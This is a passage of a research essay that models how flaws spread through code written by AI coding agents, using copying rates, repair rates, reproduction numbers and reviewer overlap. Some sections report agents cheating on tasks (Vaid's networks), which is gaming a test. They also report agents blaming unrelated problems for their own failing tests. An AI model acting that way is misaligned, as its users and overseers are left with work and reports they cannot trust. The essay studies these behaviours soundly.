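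Copying may also be weaker than these gaps suggest. Patir and colleagues showed six models either a vulnerable example or its patched version, and the vulnerable one increased vulnerable output by 1.0% to 5.5%, a difference that chance could explain. With a gap of five points and the same *u* of 9%, the share would settle at 9.5% and the seed would hardly matter after one generation. These models read examples in a prompt instead of searching a repository, so the larger gaps are probably a better guide to agents that need the surrounding code.

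### When old code stays

Most repositories keep their old functions. Suppose agents only add functions, and model each one on an existing function chosen at random. The flawed share still approaches 17.6%, but its distance from that level shrinks in proportion to

(current size / starting size)^−0.51,

where the exponent is −(*u* + *v*). The distance halves each time the code grows about 3.9 times. Here is a project that starts with 100 functions, all flawed:

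| Functions in the project | Flawed share | Flawed functions |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100% | 100 |
| 390 | 59% | 229 |
| 1,500 | 38% | 575 |
| 5,900 | 28% | about 1,650 |

Few projects grow 59-fold, so a bad start could last for the project's whole life. Even with the security reminder, the number of flawed functions keeps rising while their share falls. When the project reaches 1,000 functions, the flawed share has fallen to 21%, but that is 209 functions, more than twice as many as at the start.

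Accumulation slows change in either direction, so its effect depends on the quality of the oldest material. In research on training, keeping the original human data protects later models from decline. A sound repository gets the same protection because its good examples remain, but when the oldest material has the flaw, accumulation slows the repository's recovery.

### How quickly flaws get repaired

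The *v* of 0.42 measures how often GPT-5.6 Sol wrote sound new code beside flawed code, not how often it repaired the flawed code. Repair seems to happen much less often.

In *FeatureArc*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had ten agents build 73 features in stages. Each agent extended its own code without being told whether the earlier stages had passed. In stages that followed a failure, the agents overlooked the earlier error 94.9% of the time. They noticed it 50 times and repaired it 34 times, which implies that they repaired it in about 3.5% of those stages. Their own tests seldom helped. When a stage ended with a failing self-test, the agent usually blamed an unrelated or older problem and rarely ran the test on the earlier code to check.

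These results also give a second two-state chain, for broken features instead of vulnerabilities. Agents passed the tests of new behaviour in 70.2% of stages that followed a pass and 22.6% of stages that followed a failure, so the share of failing stages would settle at about 57%. Part of that gap exists because some features are harder than others. When Wang and colleagues compared agents on the same stage of the same task, the rates were 72.6% and 29.0%, which lowers the projected share to 49%.

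*Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports even less repair. When an agent inherited its own code and that code already failed earlier tests, only 1.9% of the next tasks ended with all the accumulated tests passing. Nobody had asked the agents to fix those failures. When the inherited code passed every earlier test and the next task wasn't already solved, agents did as well as when they started from the developers' code. The added difficulty therefore came mainly from faults that a test could detect.

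People haven't been quick to repair copied flaws either. *An Empirical Study of C++ Vulnerabilities in Crowd-Sourced Code Examples* (2019) checked 287 GitHub files containing vulnerable code from the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow and found corrections in 34. *File-Level Copying Is an Implicit Dependency in Open Source* (2026) cites a study in which fixes took a median of 27 weeks to reach other copies of a file.

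Repair can still make a large difference if it keeps pace with growth. Suppose a team repairs a fixed percentage of its existing flaws each time the code grows by 10%. At GPT-5.6 Sol's rates, repairing 3.5% each time lowers the long-run share from 17.6% to 10.5%. Repairing 10% lowers it to 6.0%, and repairing 20% lowers it to 3.6%.

### When one bad example is enough

The models above assume that an agent follows one example. In the networks built by Vaid, each agent saw the work of six neighbours. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. If those rates were constant, and each agent saw six submissions drawn at random from the previous round, the cheating share would follow

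*x*ₙ₊₁ = 0.02 + 0.42 × (1 − (1 − *x*ₙ)⁶).

The last bracket is the chance that at least one of the six is a cheat. From a seed of 1%, the share of cheats grows to 4%, 12%, 25%, 36% and 41% in five rounds and settles near 42%. But a group with no seed reaches the same level less than one round later, because 2% of agents cheat unprompted and others copy them.

About a quarter of the agents in Vaid's networks were planted to be honest. When the model accounts for them, the flaw spreads from 11% to 33% of live agents in three rounds, compared with the 30% Vaid observed on the first problem. This only checks that the model is consistent, because its rates come from the same experiment.

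The rates are also observed associations, not measured effects of seeing a cheat. No agent cheated on the second problem, so pooling it with the first widens the gap between the two rates (44% and 2%) even if no agent copies another.

Adding agents that never cheat would lower the rate of cheating by more than their share of the group. If half the agents are like Claude Opus 5.5, which never cheated in Vaid's tests, cheating in the mathematical model settles at about 13% of all work instead of 42%. If three-quarters are, it settles at about 1.3%. When fewer than about 40% of agents are susceptible, cheating is no longer copied often enough to sustain itself, and most of the remaining cheating comes from agents that cheat unprompted. A project could therefore gain a lot from mixing in resistant models, if they resist the flaw in question.

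### The reproduction number

Epidemiologists summarise an outbreak by its reproduction number, *R*, the average number of new infections that one case causes. For a flaw in a repository,

*R* = (later tasks that consult the flaw) × (chance of copying it) × (chance that the copy passes review).

A flaw spreads at first if *R* is above 1 and dies out if *R* is below 1, as in Hu and colleagues' formula for cheating. Papadopoulos and colleagues give the same condition for ideas that pass between agents. If each contact passes an idea on with probability *p*, the idea tends to spread when agents interact with more than 1/*p* others.

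Suppose five later tasks consult a flawed function before someone repairs it. That would happen if agents opened it about once every five weeks and the repair took 27 weeks. For the chance of copying, take 0.35, close to the average gap that Sun and colleagues measured in C and C++. Without review, *R* is 1.75. If review catches 50% of the copies, *R* is 0.875 and the flaw dies out. If it catches 30%, *R* is 1.225 and the flaw spreads. The threshold is

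1 − 1/1.75 ≈ 43%.

| Assumption changed | *R* if review catches 30% | *R* if review catches 50% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.23 | 0.88 |
| Ten tasks consult the flaw | 2.45 | 1.75 |
| Earlier clean-up, so only three tasks consult it | 0.74 | 0.53 |
| Agents told to follow existing style (copying chance 0.55) | 1.93 | 1.38 |
| Half the agents never copy the flaw | 0.61 | 0.44 |

The number of tasks in which agents consult the flawed code matters as much as the other two factors but is the least well known. It probably varies enormously, since a shared template might influence hundreds of tasks and a function in a forgotten folder might influence none. The value of 0.35 may be too high for an isolated flaw, because it comes from repositories where insecure examples were common.

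When a flaw dies out in this sense, agents stop copying it, but the existing copies remain. At an *R* of 0.875, one flaw leads to seven copies on average before the chain ends, and somebody still has to find them. Agents that introduce the flaw unprompted would also keep starting new chains.

An *R* above 1 doesn't guarantee an outbreak. With five tasks per flaw and an *R* of 1.225, a chain that starts from a single flaw dies out by chance nearly six times in ten. Under these assumptions, a single vulnerable function could start the cycle that Sun and colleagues describe, but probably wouldn't.

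The programmer fffej applies the same idea in *Bad code is contagious* to a simulated system of about 120 components. With an *R* of about five, a bad pattern reached roughly a quarter of them. When automatic rules protected 30% of the components, the peak fell from about 30 affected components to seven. The simulation's rates are assumed, so the results illustrate the threshold but don't show where real projects stand. The comparison with disease is also imperfect, because a repaired file doesn't become immune. An agent can put the flaw back unless a test or rule prevents it.

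Flaws spread widely by copying before agents existed. *Eradicating the Unseen* (Akhoundali, Rietveld and Hamidi, 2025) traced a short piece of JavaScript for serving files that first appeared around 2010. The code has a flaw that lets outsiders request files from beyond the intended folder. The researchers found 1,756 GitHub projects where the attack worked. The code had moved between respected learning sites and forums, where most people didn't support those who raised concerns. One reason may be that browsers clean up the dangerous address before sending it, so a developer who tries the attack in one sees it fail. Maintainers had fixed 14% of the reported cases. Popular chatbots reproduced the flaw even when asked for secure code.

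This case shows that a vulnerable pattern can persist for 15 years and reach models through training. It doesn't give a value for *R*, because nobody knows how many developers read the code and wrote something safer.

### When writers and reviewers make the same mistakes

Review lowers *R* only if the reviewer notices what the writer missed. Suppose two reviewers each catch 30% of flaws. If they miss flaws independently, together they catch 51%, and *R* in the main example is 0.86. If they always catch the same flaws, the second reviewer catches nothing new and *R* stays at 1.23. Whether the flaw spreads can therefore depend on how much the reviewers' errors overlap.

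Models' errors overlap a great deal. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found substantially more overlap among accurate models and among models from the same developer. Better models may therefore make fewer mistakes but check each other's work less independently.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated a 1986 experiment in which programmers separately wrote the same missile-defence program. They collected 48 versions from different combinations of agent, model and programming language, then ran each on a million random inputs. At least two versions failed together on 429 inputs, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of the faulty versions made the same mistake of computing the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle containing them.

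Voting among three versions still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. But more than half of the original average came from one very bad program, which the other two versions in a group could easily outvote. The worst groups of three failed 419 times because most of their members shared the same fault. Voting removed errors found in only one version but left the common ones, which are also the most likely to spread.

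*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested more programming problems (224) but mostly older models. Voting among three or five programs achieved about 44% of the improvement that independent failures would allow, and less than 30% when all the programs came from one model. Changing the prompt made almost no difference, so asking the same model to review "as a security expert" may not make its errors much more independent.

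*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) measured how many of 150 planted errors reviewers found in 30 pieces of work (code, tutorials and presentation scripts) written by a Claude model. Two reviews by that model, in fresh sessions, found 42.7% of the errors. One such review plus one by a different model found 56.7%. If those rates applied to copied vulnerabilities, and someone fixed every one found, *R* in the main example would be 1.00 with the two same-model reviews and 0.76 with the mixed pair.

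The improvement may come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from the difference between models, since the mixed pair didn't do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest outside model. A lightweight outside model did no better than the writer's own model. Sun and colleagues' agents identified about 70% of their copied vulnerabilities when asked to check their own code, which would bring *R* down to about 0.53. Catch rates seem to vary so much with the task and the model that a project would have to measure its own, for instance by planting known flaws in a sample of changes and counting how many the reviewer catches.

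### An experiment that would test the projections

Existing experiments that chain coding tasks come close to testing these projections, but they don't follow a seeded flaw. In a benchmark by Orlanski and colleagues, an agent builds on its own code across 98 milestones. Pass rates fell from 80% to 38%, but the benchmark records only passes and failures. Pan and colleagues ran each later task from both the developers' code and the agent's own. This is the right kind of comparison, but it covered only three tasks in a row.

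A direct test could start with a small repository containing six functions like `read_name`, and 17 tasks that each ask for another. A fresh agent would do each task, and its code would enter the repository if it passed the ordinary tests. By the end the repository would have grown to 23 functions, close to the 3.9-fold growth at which the excess should halve. The researchers would run the same tasks in the same order three times, starting with none, one or all six of the functions missing the length check. After each task, they would test every function with an over-long message that the agents never see. The experiment could build on the tasks and test pipeline that Sun and colleagues have published.

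The repository that starts without flaws would serve as the control. Recording which files each agent opens would give the number of tasks that consult each flaw, which is the missing factor in *R*. The researchers should also count changes to old functions separately from new functions, so that they don't confuse writing sound code with repairing flawed code. Further versions could add a reviewer from the same model or a different one, and adjust the review so that its catch rate is above 43% in some runs and below it in others.

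A separate set of chains would replace all the old functions in every generation. GPT-5.6 Sol's rates predict that after three generations, 27% of the code will be flawed if all of it was flawed at the start, and 16% if none of it was. Detecting that difference reliably would take about 190 chains from each start. By the fifth generation, the predicted difference is under three points, and detecting it would take about 3,000 chains from each start. It is therefore better to measure the seed's influence in the early generations and the level at which the flaw settles in the later ones.

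The researchers should write down their predictions first, as Vaid did. If the flawed share converges near 18% from both starts, the two-state chain is a reasonable model. If the two starts settle at different levels, agents are probably responding to how common the flaw is, and the first few functions in a project matter much more than these calculations imply. If the flawed share in the growing repositories keeps climbing even when review catches well over 43% of the copies, either each flaw influences more than five tasks or agents copy it more readily than they did in the single-step tests. The researchers could tell which from the record of opened files.
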